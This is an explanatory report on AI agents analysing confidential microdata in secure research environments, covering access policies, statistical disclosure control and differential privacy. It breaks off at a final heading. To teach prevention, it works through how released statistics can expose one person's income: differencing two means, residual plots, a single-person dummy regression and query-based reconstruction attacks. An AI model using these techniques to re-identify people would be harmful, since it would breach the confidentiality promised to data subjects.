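# How an AI agent should behave when analysing confidential microdata in a secure environment

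## Confidential microdata, secure environments and AI agents

Microdata are data with one record per person, household or firm, such as census returns, tax records or hospital admissions. Statistical offices, health services and universities hold large amounts of them. Much research in epidemiology and labour economics depends on microdata, because published tables only allow comparisons between groups chosen in advance. The holders have promised confidentiality to the people in the records, so they cannot freely hand out copies. They let approved researchers work inside a secure environment, a restricted computing system where everything is checked before it leaves. Depending on the country and field, such a system is called a trusted research environment, secure data environment or research data centre.

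Until recently, researchers wrote these analyses themselves. AI agents can now do that work. An AI agent is a language model that plans steps, writes and runs code, reads the results and continues until the task is done. It can compute many more statistics in an afternoon than a person would, and the model may run on a computer that the data holder does not control. Both facts change the risk of disclosure, in which someone learns something about an identifiable person or firm from what has left the environment.

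### Why a record without a name can still identify someone

Data holders begin by removing names, addresses and official numbers. The *Catalogue of services* (2026) from CBS, the Dutch statistical office, describes the usual method, which replaces these direct identifiers with a unique code. The catalogue warns that the remaining detail may still reveal who someone is once a user combines several datasets. Even within one dataset, a neighbour or employer who already knows someone's age and district, and perhaps their illness, can look for the row that matches.

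The running example from here on is an invented file that links health records to earnings. It includes 12 patients with a given condition in one district.

| Patients in the district with the condition | Number | Mean income |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 12 | 50,000 |
| Under 80 | 11 | 30,000 |

The file has no names, but only one of the 12 patients is 80 or older. Anyone who knows a man of that age in that district with that illness can identify his row and read his income and everything else in it. Under Statistics Denmark's *Rules on transfer of analysis results*, a dataset of individual incomes or education levels is therefore still microdata even after the coded civil registration number is removed.

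A common measure of this exposure is k, the smallest number of people who share any one combination of identifying characteristics. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (2022), a study based on interviews with 22 operators of secure environments, describes a file that groups patients by age and gender with at least four in every category, so that k is 4. The invented file has a k of 1 for the combination of district, condition and age band. Wider age bands would raise k but would rule out research questions about the very old. Removing identifiers can also go wrong. One operator in the study had supplied a field that normally held the names of hospitals and other facilities but in some records held private addresses. Researchers saw the addresses before the operator withdrew the data, though nothing left the environment.

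### From project approval to release

Around 2000, researchers who wanted detailed microdata often had to travel to a site in the data holder's offices. According to DRAGoN's *The present and future of confidential microdata access*, the report of a 2021 expert workshop, the Danish statistical office set up the first virtual site in 2002, which let researchers across Denmark work from their own desks. Much of Europe followed. Some holders restrict access further with a remote job server, which accepts code, runs it on the confidential records and returns only the results.

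The Secure Research Service of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) had 868 active projects in July 2026. The ONS organises its controls under the Five Safes framework: safe projects, safe people, safe settings, safe data and safe outputs.

Researchers must first get their project approved. The ONS accepts only ethical research with a public benefit. In the Netherlands, the head of the statistical office (CBS) must authorise the researcher's organisation. Staff and researchers then meet to decide whether the project is feasible and which datasets it needs, and the law allows CBS to provide only those datasets. Approval also limits how researchers may use the records. Federal Statistical Research Data Centers' *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), which covers access to confidential US Census Bureau data, permits only statistical uses, which describe groups, and forbids anyone to use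 the records to make decisions about a particular person or business.

Safe people are researchers who are trained, accredited and liable to penalties if they break the rules. In the US centres they take on "Special Sworn Status", which exposes them to the same penalties as Census Bureau employees: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Their duty of confidentiality lasts for life. An AI agent cannot swear an oath or go to prison, so this part of the framework can apply to it only through the person who runs it. *Rules for researchers*, from the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC), sets a partial precedent. UK LLC is a secure environment for de-identified data on people in long-running population studies, and it holds supervisors responsible for what their students do there. If a student breaches the rules, both can lose access.

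The setting controls access to the data. Researchers at the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers use terminals without hard drives, the records stay on central servers, and the network has no email or internet. The Dutch arrangement is less strict about location. An authorised researcher logs in from a secure workplace and sees the records on an ordinary monitor, but cannot download them. Safe data means that the holder has de-identified the records before researchers get access. How much detail the holder must remove depends on the other safeguards. DRAGoN observes that the tighter control in virtual centres allowed holders to offer more detailed data, which implies that loosening the setting also weakens the case for offering that detail.

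The last stage is the release of outputs. An output is any table, figure, estimate, text, code file or model that someone asks to take out of the environment, and it is released when it leaves with approval. Before release, people or software check it against the rules of statistical disclosure control, such as a minimum number of people behind each statistic. UK LLC requires researchers to submit a request even for a single number that they could easily remember or write down.

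### How an agent works through a dataset

An agent consists of a language model and a program around it. Suppose a researcher asks whether patients with the condition in the invented file earn less than their neighbours. The model writes a plan and a first piece of code, in R or Python. The program runs that code on the records and adds the printed output to the model's next input. The model then writes more code, or corrects the first piece if it failed, and the loop continues until the model returns an answer. One continuous run of this kind is called a session.

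Anything the code prints becomes part of the model's input. An analyst who opens an unfamiliar file will usually look at the first few rows to learn what the columns contain. When an agent does the same, the model processes the records of the people in those rows, even if the final answer has nothing to do with them.

The loop also accumulates results. In the invented file, the agent may compute the mean income of the 12 patients, find 50,000 surprisingly high for the district, suspect an outlier and compute the mean again for the 11 patients under 80, which is 30,000. Each step is good statistical practice. But the 12 incomes add up to 600,000 and the 11 incomes to 330,000, so the remaining patient's income must be 270,000. If the agent reports both means and the environment releases them, a reader can work out that income even though the agent never printed the patient's row.

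### Two boundaries a record can cross

Confidential records can leave a secure environment at two boundaries. The first is between the environment and the public, where outputs are checked before release. The second is between the environment and whoever hosts the model. If the model runs on a company's servers, the agent sends its printed results there at every step, including any rows of microdata, before anyone has requested a release or reviewed the results. Records can therefore leave the environment even if nothing is published.

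Several American data holders now treat this second crossing as a breach in itself. NSHAP's *AI Policy Statement* (2026), from a US study of health and ageing, says that public AI platforms retain what users give them and may use it for any purpose, so uploading data amounts to redistributing it. The National Institutes of Health notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) covers both boundaries for human genomic data from NIH's controlled-access repositories. Researchers may not share the data with public generative AI tools, which count as unauthorised users, or share generative models that they have trained on the data.

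A model that runs on the environment's own machines sends nothing to an outside host. QDR's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Large Language Models (LLMs)*, the policy of a data repository at Syracuse University, bases its main distinction on this. It allows models that run locally and have no external connection during use, and it keeps the more sensitive classes of data away from online systems that are not verifiably isolated from the internet. The policy also acknowledges that nobody can directly verify what companies say about their handling of data. The real difference between local and hosted models seems to be that an operator can inspect its own network but has to rely on a contract with an outside host. ICPSR (2024), a large social science archive in Michigan, allows more reliance on such contracts, since its criteria for acceptable models cover whether the provider retains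 user data as well as whether the model is within a secure network.

Local models have their own drawbacks. *NHS Secure Data Environments, University Compute Infrastructure, and the UK's International Competitiveness*, an undated policy paper, argues that most of the health service's regional environments lack the graphics processors that modern AI needs, and that where they are available, they typically come bundled with commercial cloud services at four to ten times the price of university machines. DARE UK's *FRIDGE unlocking AI supercomputing for secure sensitive data research* describes an attempt to get round this by building secure environments inside the UK's AI supercomputers. An operator can also use only models whose weights it can obtain, and how well those do the work has to be tested. A local model also doesn't help with the first boundary, because the two means reveal the 270,000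 wherever the model runs.

An intermediate design could follow the model of a remote job server. Participants in the DRAGoN workshop expected researchers to develop code on synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the properties of the real ones. The environment would then run the finished code and check the results. A hosted agent could work the same way and never receive a real record. However, every real result the agent reads is a release, so a session of fifty turns on the real data would need fifty output checks.

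### What secure environments currently allow

Policy on AI in secure environments first dealt with exporting models that researchers had trained on the data. Of the 22 operators covered by *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, five allowed such exports in 2022, eight prohibited them and five were willing to consider them. An agent raises the opposite problem, because somebody has to bring an already trained model into the environment.

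UK LLC has quickly tightened its rules on importing models. Its policy of 11 December 2025 let researchers ask to import models, including pre-trained ones, if they named the model, linked to its repository and explained how their analyses would stay within the approved project. That policy already banned all model exports because participants' attributes could be embedded in a model's weights. The version of 21 May 2026 keeps the export ban and also bars researchers from bringing in pre-trained or partially trained models, weights or related training materials "under any circumstances". An otherwise identical UK LLC text is dated 20 April 2025, probably a mistake for 2026, so the import ban may have come a month earlier than the current page suggests.

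The May text refers to possible concerns among participants and the public about security, disclosure and biased findings, but cites no incident. It describes the policy as cautious and says that the range of what researchers may import is expected to broaden as the risks become clearer. Researchers may still use AI methods if they build their models inside the environment, although adding such a method to an approved project requires new ethical approval and ultimately a new application. The policy comes close to a complete ban on agents, because every useful language model is pre-trained.

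OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy* (October 2025), which NHS England approved for research on its patient records, reaches much the same result by listing methods. Studies may not run large language models or other generative AI without prior written permission, even if the researcher intends to release nothing from them. The list also excludes random forests and k-means clustering, so the policy does not single out language models. OpenSAFELY's stated considerations include computing costs, the difficulty of checking outputs, privacy, and the support of patients and family doctors.

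Denmark has partly taken the opposite approach. Statistics Denmark's *The research machine* describes a coding assistant that the office has installed on its research servers to help users with SAS, SPSS, Python, Stata and R. The assistant uses qwen2.5-coder, an open model from Alibaba (the page credits Ollama, whose software runs such models). Although it runs locally, users must not enter data of any kind. Denmark thus allows a model to help with code, but a person has to run the code and read the result. An agent that fed even its first table back to the model would seem to break the rule.

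Some data holders also set conditions for exporting trained models instead of banning it. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, from the University of Dundee's health data centre, says that staff will attack a trained model to measure how much it discloses. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers pass trained models to third parties if the models cannot return participants' records or generate equivalent ones.

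The ten user rules that CBS (2025) sets for its Dutch environment do not mention AI, but they apply to at least one kind of agent. Anyone who can see the researcher's screen must hold a valid confidentiality statement, and the researcher may not copy data from the screen in any way. A researcher who logs in from a laptop on which a hosted assistant captures the display would break the copying rule, and probably the rule about who can see the screen, even without sending a file to the export folder.

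## How tables and statistics reveal individuals

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identity disclosure, in which someone links released data to a particular person, from attribute disclosure, in which someone works out a new value, exact or estimated, for that person. In the invented file, picking out the one patient aged 80 or over is identity disclosure, and working out his income is attribute disclosure.

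With published counts, the second step often needs a second table. sdctools' *Frequency tables*, an online chapter of the same handbook, gives the example of 70 people in one area, of whom only one is a single woman. A table of marital status by sex lets a neighbour find her but adds little to what the neighbour knew. Another table splits the same people by working hours and shows that she works 15 hours or less. In a real case the chapter describes from the 2001 UK census, an area of 184 people had one man aged 85 or over. Without disclosure control, anyone living there could have learned from a further table that he had poor health and a limiting long-term illness.

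Group disclosure, also called class disclosure, reveals information about people without identifying any of them. In another of the chapter's tables, all six married people in an area work full time, so anyone who knows that a resident is married also knows that resident's working pattern. A larger group would be no safer if everyone in it still had the same value. Zeros can reveal just as much, so UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* bars every count below 10, including zero, from leaving its environment. Other zeros are harmless because people would already expect them. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023), a manual from a UK project on semi-automatic checking, gives the example of a table with no 16-year-old graduates.

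### Rules for a single cell

Statistical disclosure control begins with tests on each cell of a table. Let N be the number of people or firms contributing to a cell and X the total of their values, with x₁ the largest value, x₂ the second largest and so on.

| Rule | The cell is unsafe when |
|---|---|
| Minimum count, with threshold T | N < T |
| (n,k) dominance | x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × X |
| p% | X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁ |

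The minimum-count rule deals with cells that have few contributors. If a cell has one contributor, its total is that person's value. If it has two, each can subtract their own value from the total to get the other's. Three is the smallest number at which no single contributor can do this.

Hundepool and colleagues see little point in requiring more than 3 contributors per cell, since a statistical office cannot know how many of them might pool their figures. If 99 of 100 companies in a cell publish their accounts, anyone can subtract those figures from the total to find the last company's. Ritchie reports that most organisations nevertheless require 5 or 10, to leave a margin for error and make differencing less likely. A mean can also reveal individual answers when the group is very small and the scale is short. If three people rate their health from 1 to 5 and the mean is 5, all three answered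 5.

The count has to refer to people, which is easy to get wrong in code. A hospital file has one row per admission, so 12 rows may belong to three patients. An agent that counts rows can therefore approve a cell that has too few patients.

Dominance rules apply to totals and means, where one large value can outweigh many small ones. Hundepool and colleagues imagine a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the turnover. The cell passes any ordinary threshold, yet its total is a close estimate of that company's turnover. A (1,90) rule would block the cell because the largest contributor has more than 90% of the total.

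The (1,90) rule does not account for what the contributors themselves know. The second-largest contributor can subtract its own value, x₂, from the total, X, to estimate the largest value, x₁. This estimate is too high by X − x₁ − x₂, the sum of all the smaller values. The p% rule requires that error to be at least p% of x₁.

| | Total | Largest | Second largest | Estimate of the largest | Error |
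|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 100,000 | 50,000 | 49,000 | 51,000 | 2% |
| Cell B | 110,000 | 52,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 15.4% |

Cell A easily passes the (1,90) rule, since its largest contributor has only half the total, but it fails the p% rule at p = 10. Cell B passes the p% rule at p = 10, but the corresponding two-contributor dominance rule, with k at 90.9, would block it because its top two values add up to 102,000 and the limit is 100,000. Hundepool and colleagues consider this overprotection and recommend the p% rule.

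Both rules assume that no value is negative, but income from self-employment can be. The handbook says offices must keep k and p secret, so an agent that checks its own results should not print these parameters in its report. Ritchie doubts that dominance matters much in research, because the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest value only by knowing its own rank and guessing the smaller values well. Ritchie advises checkers to worry only when the group is small and easily recognised and its largest members have far higher values than the rest. Patients in a single district could meet those conditions.

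### Suppression, rounding and coarser categories

When a table cell fails a disclosure check, the analyst can hide it, make it less precise or merge it with another cell. Ritchie illustrates these options with a table of former students from three kinds of institution. The two smallest counts of women in the table are unsafe because they fall below a threshold of 10.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
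| University | 212 | 104 | 316 |
| College | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Vocational school | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Total | 251 | 116 | 367 |

Hiding the 8 and the 4 is called primary suppression. It fails here because a reader can subtract the 21 men from the college total of 29 to recover the 8. Secondary suppression prevents this by also hiding cells that would be safe on their own.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
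| University | 212 | 104 | 316 |
| College | hidden | hidden | 29 |
| Vocational school | hidden | hidden | 22 |
| Total | 251 | 116 | 367 |

A reader can still work out a range for the hidden numbers. The two hidden counts of women must add up to 12, so the college figure lies between 0 and 12. That range is wide enough to give some protection, but in other tables the totals may narrow it to a few values. Hundepool and colleagues therefore calculate the range for every suppressed cell and compare it with the protection the cell needs. Totals of money need the same check because they can reveal a hidden figure exactly. In their example, a sector produces 56,600 million euros and two of its three subsectors produce 47,600 million and 8,002 million, so the suppressed third subsector must produce 998 million.

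Rounding keeps every cell but makes its exact value uncertain. Here is the same table with each entry rounded to the nearest 5.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 210 | 105 | 315 |
| College | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Vocational school | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 250 | 115 | 365 |

After rounding, the vocational row no longer adds up, and the mismatch narrows down the number of women. A rounded 20 stands for 18 to 22, so the row has at least 18 men and at most 22 people in total, which means at most 4 women. The number of women is rounded to 5, so it is at least 3 and must be either 3 or 4.

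sdctools advises against such conventional rounding as protection because readers can unpick it in this way. Random rounding moves each count up or down by chance, with the nearer multiple more likely. To base 3, for instance, a count of 1 becomes 0 with probability 2/3 and 3 with probability 1/3. Controlled rounding chooses the rounded values together so that rows and columns still add up, which removes the clue but takes much more computation.

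Coarser categories avoid both gaps and false numbers. If the researcher merges colleges with vocational schools, every cell passes.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 212 | 104 | 316 |
| Other | 39 | 12 | 51 |
| Total | 251 | 116 | 367 |

Once the categories are merged, nobody can compare the two kinds of institution. Ritchie says that researcher training recommends merging over the other remedies, partly because researchers who merge two categories are likely to use the merged version in later tables too.

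### Two safe tables that expose one income

All these rules and remedies treat one table at a time, but differencing works by subtracting one table from another. Suppose the second-highest income among the 12 patients in the invented file is 60,000, and the environment applies a threshold of 10 and a p% rule with p = 10. The last column shows the unpublished cell that a reader gets by subtraction.

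| | All ages | Under 80 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Total income | 600,000 | 330,000 | 270,000 |
| Largest income | 270,000 | 60,000 | 270,000 |
| Total without the two largest | 270,000 | at least 210,000 | 0 |
| 10% of the largest | 27,000 | 6,000 | 27,000 |
| Threshold of 10 | pass | pass | fail |
| p% rule | pass | pass | fail |

The first total passes the p% rule by a factor of ten. The patient with 60,000 could subtract his own income and conclude that nobody else earns more than 540,000, which is twice the true maximum. The second total passes by a similar margin. Someone could detect the leak with these rules only by applying them to the difference between the two totals, which appears in neither table.

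Most standard remedies do little here. Suppression would not change either table, because neither contains a small cell, and sdctools states that it does not protect against differencing. A threshold of 12 would block the second table, but the same leak would occur in a district with 24 patients, 23 of them under 80.

Rounding helps only if it is coarse. If the agent reports both means to the nearest thousand, the first total could be off by 6,000 and the second by 5,500, so the missing income lies between 258,500 and 281,500, within about 4% of the true figure. Rounding both patient counts to 10 but leaving the means exact is not much better, because a reader who knows that the two groups differ by one man can still place that man's income between 210,000 and 270,000. Adding random noise to each result, the basis of differential privacy, also makes the difference less exact.

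### Results that are not tables

A minimum or maximum is often one person's value. The maximum income in the invented file is 270,000, and the agent could reveal it with a single table. An extreme value also reveals a limit on everyone else's value in the group. ACRO, the checking software described in *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022), does not report maxima and minima for the cells of a table. Ritchie would allow extremes that follow from the definition of a variable, such as 0% and 100%, or that nobody would find informative, such as a lowest wage equal to the legal minimum. Agents need particular care here because the usual summary command in Python prints the minimum and maximum next to the mean, and an agent can easily paste the whole block into a report.

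Percentiles are less risky because a reader must know where someone ranks before learning much. Ritchie's test requires enough people on both sides of the percentile. For the percentile at share q of N people, the smaller of q × N and (1 − q) × N must be at least the threshold. With 500 people and a threshold of 10, the median passes but the 99th percentile fails, since only five people are above it. The median income of the 12 patients would also fail, since only six people are on each side. UK LLC's rule is looser and requires only that a median be based on at least 10 people. Two percentiles can also be too close together. Among 100 people, only one lies between the 10th and 11th percentiles.

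A residual plot can contain the microdata. A residual is a person's actual value minus the value a model predicts. The usual plot has one dot per person, with the prediction on one axis and the residual on the other, so adding the two coordinates gives the person's actual value. A dot at a predicted income of 40,000 and a residual of 230,000 belongs to someone who earns 270,000. Ritchie treats scatter plots as tables in which many cells have a count of one, and warns that some image formats store the exact coordinates. He would still release a scatter plot of wages against age if nobody could plausibly identify a person from a dot. That is reasonable for a national survey, but much less so for data that include the only rich patient in a district.

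Survival curves show what share of a group remains alive, in treatment or in a study over time. Each step down is one or more people leaving. Older guidance required enough people at every step. *Towards a comprehensive theory and practice of output SDC* (Derrick, Green and colleagues, September 2023) still required this, but a month later Ritchie's guide called for checking only the numbers at the start and end. Ritchie argues that everyone on the curve shares the same characteristics apart from the exit date, so a reader learns nothing new about a person from a single exit. Calendar dates, very long stays and repeated breakdowns remain a concern. If only one person in the full dataset leaves on day 7, separate curves for men and women reveal that person's sex, and further curves by age and ethnicity add to the description.

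### Classes of statistic with similar risks

Analysts use too many methods for each to have its own rule. The SACRO project therefore grouped statistics with a similar mathematical form and the same risks and remedies, and called the groups "statbarns". Safe Researcher Training (2025), a UK course for users of secure environments, now teaches the scheme. According to *Quantitative Data*, a guide for output checkers, the project had identified 14 statbarns by July 2025 and fully described 12. These are the main ones, with Ritchie's ratings.

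| Class | Examples | Rating | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Counts, percentages, histograms | Unsafe, high risk | Small cells, differencing, group disclosure |
| Extreme values | Minimum, maximum | Unsafe, high risk | One person's value, group disclosure |
| Linear aggregates | Means, totals | Unsafe, medium risk | Small cells, differencing, dominance |
| Position | Median, percentiles | Unsafe, low risk | Group disclosure |
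| Odds and risk ratios | Odds of illness in smokers and non-smokers | Unsafe, low risk | Recovery of the underlying counts |
| Survival tables | Survival rates and curves | Unsafe, low risk | Extreme durations, repeated breakdowns |
| Coefficients of association | Regression coefficients, correlations | Safe | Too few observations, tables in disguise |
| Shape | Standard deviation, skewness | Safe | Too few observations |

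"Unsafe" here means that someone must check the particular result before release. A safe statistic needs at most a simple formal check, whatever data it comes from. Derrick and colleagues class a statistic as safe if the answer to three questions is no: whether small numbers or extreme values can make it revealing, whether comparing it with the same statistic calculated with one more observation creates a risk, and whether it has any other reasonable risk of its own.

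Most regression coefficients pass disclosure checks because each depends on every record and on every other variable in the model. Adding one person shifts all the coefficients at once, and the published numbers do not contain enough information to work out that person's data. Many environments still require at least 10 residual degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. With fewer, the model comes close to fitting every record exactly.

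The second check is for saturation, which occurs when all the explanatory variables are categories and the model includes every combination of them. Such a regression gives the same information as a table of means. Ritchie gives the example of a wage model with indicators for men, white workers and white men, from which a reader can calculate the mean wage of each of the four groups. When this model appeared in an exam for output checkers, the vast majority of candidates did not notice that it was saturated.

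A regression can reveal one person's income if a dummy variable identifies only that person. Suppose an agent regresses the income of the 12 patients on an indicator that is 1 for anyone aged 80 or over, and only one man is that old. The intercept is the mean income of the other 11, which is 30,000. The coefficient is 240,000, and adding the two gives the man's income, 270,000. With 12 observations and two coefficients, the model has exactly 10 residual degrees of freedom. Ritchie's rules would still block it, because they prohibit any regression on a single yes/no variable.

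They would not stop a larger model with the same flaw. If the agent adds age and sex as explanatory variables and uses thousands of patients, an indicator that applies to only one man still forces the model to fit his income exactly. Anyone who knows his age and sex can put them into the published equation and calculate his income. Ritchie accepts this but considers the risk negligible, because the reader must know the person's value on every explanatory variable. That argument is convincing for a model with twenty clinical measurements, but less so when any neighbour would know the variables. An agent that automatically turns each category into its own indicator can easily create one that applies to a single person.

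Standard deviations can also reveal an individual's value. If two groups differ by one person, anyone who has both standard deviations and one of the means can calculate that person's value. The formula gives two possible answers, but in the invented file one of them is a negative income of 210,000, which can be ruled out. Withholding one mean would therefore not protect the man if the agent had reported both standard deviations. Ritchie still counts standard deviations as safe statistics because a researcher is unlikely to publish that combination, but an agent that prints the same summary statistics for every subgroup would produce it routinely.

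These ratings depend on assumptions about who does the analysis. Ritchie writes that a researcher would have to be "extraordinarily incompetent and energetic" to get a disclosive result from a regression, and he leaves deliberate misuse to the vetting of researchers. An agent can fit several hundred models in an afternoon, and one careless specification among them would be enough to produce a disclosive result.

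### Why agents make differencing more likely

There is little evidence on how often differencing exposes people in research. Ritchie expects it to be a problem within projects rather than between them, because different researchers select and clean data in their own ways and often cannot reproduce each other's numbers. An agent's session carries the within-project risk because the agent uses the same file and mostly the same definitions throughout, so its groups nest exactly and a difference of one between two counts corresponds to a real person.

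An agent can produce such differences through ordinary steps, without intending to find anyone. It may check for an outlier, as in the invented file, or add education to a model and lose the one patient whose education is missing. It may also change the boundaries of a category. In an example from sdctools, one table has six men who work under 20 hours and another has seven who work under 25, so one man works between 20 and 24. Searching for subgroups produces many more of these differences. Five yes/no characteristics define 3⁵ = 243 groups, since the agent can require, exclude or ignore each one, and the narrower groups often differ from similar groups by very few people.

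The work of checking grows faster than the number of results. With r releases there are r(r − 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is 45 for 10 releases and 4,950 for 100. Most pairs are harmless because the groups differ by many people or do not overlap, but someone has to compare them to know. Individual values can also be revealed by combining more than two results. In the suppressed subsector example, recovering the 998 took three published numbers. A reader can add, subtract or leave out each of 10 totals, which gives 29,524 different combinations even if no total is used twice.

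The number of pairs of results that can be compared depends on who receives them. If an agent tries 200 subgroups and the researcher releases five, the public can compare only 10 pairs, but a company that hosts the model has received all 200 results and could compare 19,900. Results can also be compared with earlier releases, including those from other projects that used the same definitions. Participants in the DRAGoN workshop worried about how much is already public and noted a lack of solutions for this kind of secondary disclosure.

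Some table servers, which let users build their own tables without seeing the records, avoid the problem by allowing only certain combinations of variables. The data holder works out in advance which combinations are acceptable, taking differencing into account, and the server blocks the rest. Such limits are much harder to enforce when an agent can run any code on the microdata. A weaker safeguard is for the agent to fix the categories before its first query and keep to them. In the invented file, it would then never have computed a separate mean for patients under 80. The drawback is that it would have to report a mean of 50,000 for a group in which 11 of the 12 patients earn 30,000 on average.

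## Differential privacy for an agent that asks many questions

Nobody can compare every combination of results that an agent might produce in a long session, and differential privacy makes this unnecessary. The data holder adds enough random noise to each answer to limit how much all the answers together can depend on any one person's record. This limit holds whatever a reader already knows and however they combine the answers.

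The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks one person's record. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a count plus noise. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) measures the privacy loss. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with a person's record as without it. If ε is 0.1, the factor is 1.1. Delta (δ) allows a small departure from that limit. It has to be far smaller than 1/n for a file of n people, because a procedure that picked one person at random and published that person's whole record would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n.

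The guarantee does not stop readers from learning general patterns. If a noisy table shows that nearly everyone with the condition earns under 40,000, a neighbour will assume the same of a particular patient, and would do so even if that patient's record were missing from the file.

### How much noise one record requires

The sensitivity of a query (Δ) is the most that one person's record can change the exact answer, which is 1 for a count of patients. The Laplace mechanism adds random noise x with density proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where the scale b is Δ/ε. The standard deviation of the noise is b√2. One record shifts the exact answer by at most Δ, so it changes the density at any output by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε, the limit in the definition. With ε = 1, the noise added to the count of 12 patients in the invented file would have a standard deviation of 1.4, and 95% of answers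 would fall within 3 of the true count.

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise instead. A small shift in a normal curve changes its density by a factor that grows without limit in the tails, so this mechanism needs a δ above zero. It becomes worthwhile when the agent asks many questions.

Totals need more care, because a new patient could have any income. The holder must first cap each income at a figure chosen without looking at the data. A cap of 100,000 would lower the 12 patients' total from 600,000 to 430,000. With ε = 1, the noise on that total has a standard deviation of 141,000, or about 12,000 on the mean.

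Sensitivity also depends on how many other records can be linked to one record. If a patient can have up to 40 admissions, a count of admissions has a sensitivity of 40. *PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026), which describes a system that answers plain-language questions about hospital records, shows that two correct versions of a query can need different amounts of noise. A query that counts the patients to whom cardiologists prescribed a drug can go through the prescriptions table or through medication orders and visits. Both routes give the same number, but the second can need less noise because one cardiologist may have hundreds of prescriptions, while a visit may have only a few orders.

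### Why unlimited accurate answers expose the records

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that no system can give accurate answers to unlimited questions and still protect the records. Suppose each of n people has a secret yes-or-no value, such as whether they have a medical condition. An attacker may name any group of these people and ask how many have the condition, and every answer is within E of the true count.

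The attacker searches for any list of n guesses that fits all the answers to within E. For the group of people who have the condition but are listed as healthy, the true count is the group's full size and the list's count is zero. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so the group can have at most 2E members. The same argument applies to healthy people listed as ill, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. In a file of 10,000 patients with answers never off by more than 25, the attacker gets at least 99% of the patients right.

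That attack needs an answer for every possible group, which is far too many to ask for. The second part of the result gives a more practical attack, which works if the errors are well below √n (100 in this file). It uses random groups, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than n. An ordinary computer can then solve for the records. An agent can write a loop to ask that many questions, although no researcher would type them by hand.

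The proof applies even if the errors are not random, as with rounding. Counts rounded to the nearest 5 are off by at most 2, so an attacker who could ask about every group would be wrong about at most 8 people, however large the file. A data holder therefore has to increase the errors as the number of questions grows, or stop answering at some point.

### What 200 questions cost

Differential privacy quantifies that choice. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) gives the basic composition rule that the ε values of separate answers add up. The holder sets a maximum total, called the privacy budget, and stops answering once the agent has used it up.

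Suppose an agent asks 200 counting queries about the invented file, with a total ε of 1. Under basic composition each query gets an ε of 1/200, so the Laplace noise has a scale of 200 and a standard deviation of 283.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy gives a tighter total for Gaussian noise. It measures privacy loss by a different number, ρ (rho). A count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ costs ρ = 1/(2σ²), and these costs also add up. A total of ρ then implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

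ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

For ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, ρ is 0.01747. Each of the 200 queries gets an equal share of 0.0000873, which gives noise with a standard deviation of 75.7. This noise grows with the square root of the number of queries, rather than in proportion to the number as it does under basic composition.

| Counting queries | Standard deviation, Laplace | Standard deviation, Gaussian |
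|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 14 | 17 |
| 200 | 283 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 1,414 | 169 |

Gaussian noise is the better choice from about 15 queries upwards. At 200 queries, neither method gives a usable count for a group of 12 patients. The Gaussian answer would be below zero 44% of the time and within 12 of the true count 13% of the time. For a group of 12,000 patients, the same noise would cause an error of 0.6%, which most research could tolerate.

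Noise also creates false findings. The largest of 200 such errors is typically around 220, so an agent that looks through its answers for the most striking small subgroup will mostly find noise. The agent needs to know the standard deviation of each answer and report it with the result.

Questions about groups that do not overlap use much less of the privacy budget. In a table of patients by district, each patient appears in one cell, so adding or removing a patient changes only one count. The holder can then add Laplace noise of scale 1 to each of the 200 cells for a total ε of 1. This is called parallel composition. The noise on the count of 12 again has a standard deviation of 1.4. An agent can therefore learn much more from the same budget by planning one table in advance than by asking 200 overlapping questions as it goes.

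In the earlier table of former students, suppressing four cells left a reader knowing only that the number of women at college was between 0 and 12. Laplace noise at ε = 1, applied to this table alone, would give a figure within 3 of the true count of 8 in 95% of cases, without removing any cells. The noise would also hide whether any one woman is in the count.

Parallel composition is easy to misapply, so an agent should probably not do its own privacy accounting. In *DPrivBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge whether 713 stated privacy guarantees were true. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, was right 99.5% of the time on textbook mechanisms. GPT-5.5 was the best model on 125 harder cases, mostly from research papers, and was right 88% of the time.

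One of those cases required each group to be separate only from the next one on the list, so the first and third groups could share people, which breaks parallel composition. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected this error in one of five attempts, and no other model detected it. The models could not use tools, and stronger models have appeared since. Even so, Wang and colleagues consider human-verified software libraries essential for real deployments.

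### Budgets for an agent that adapts

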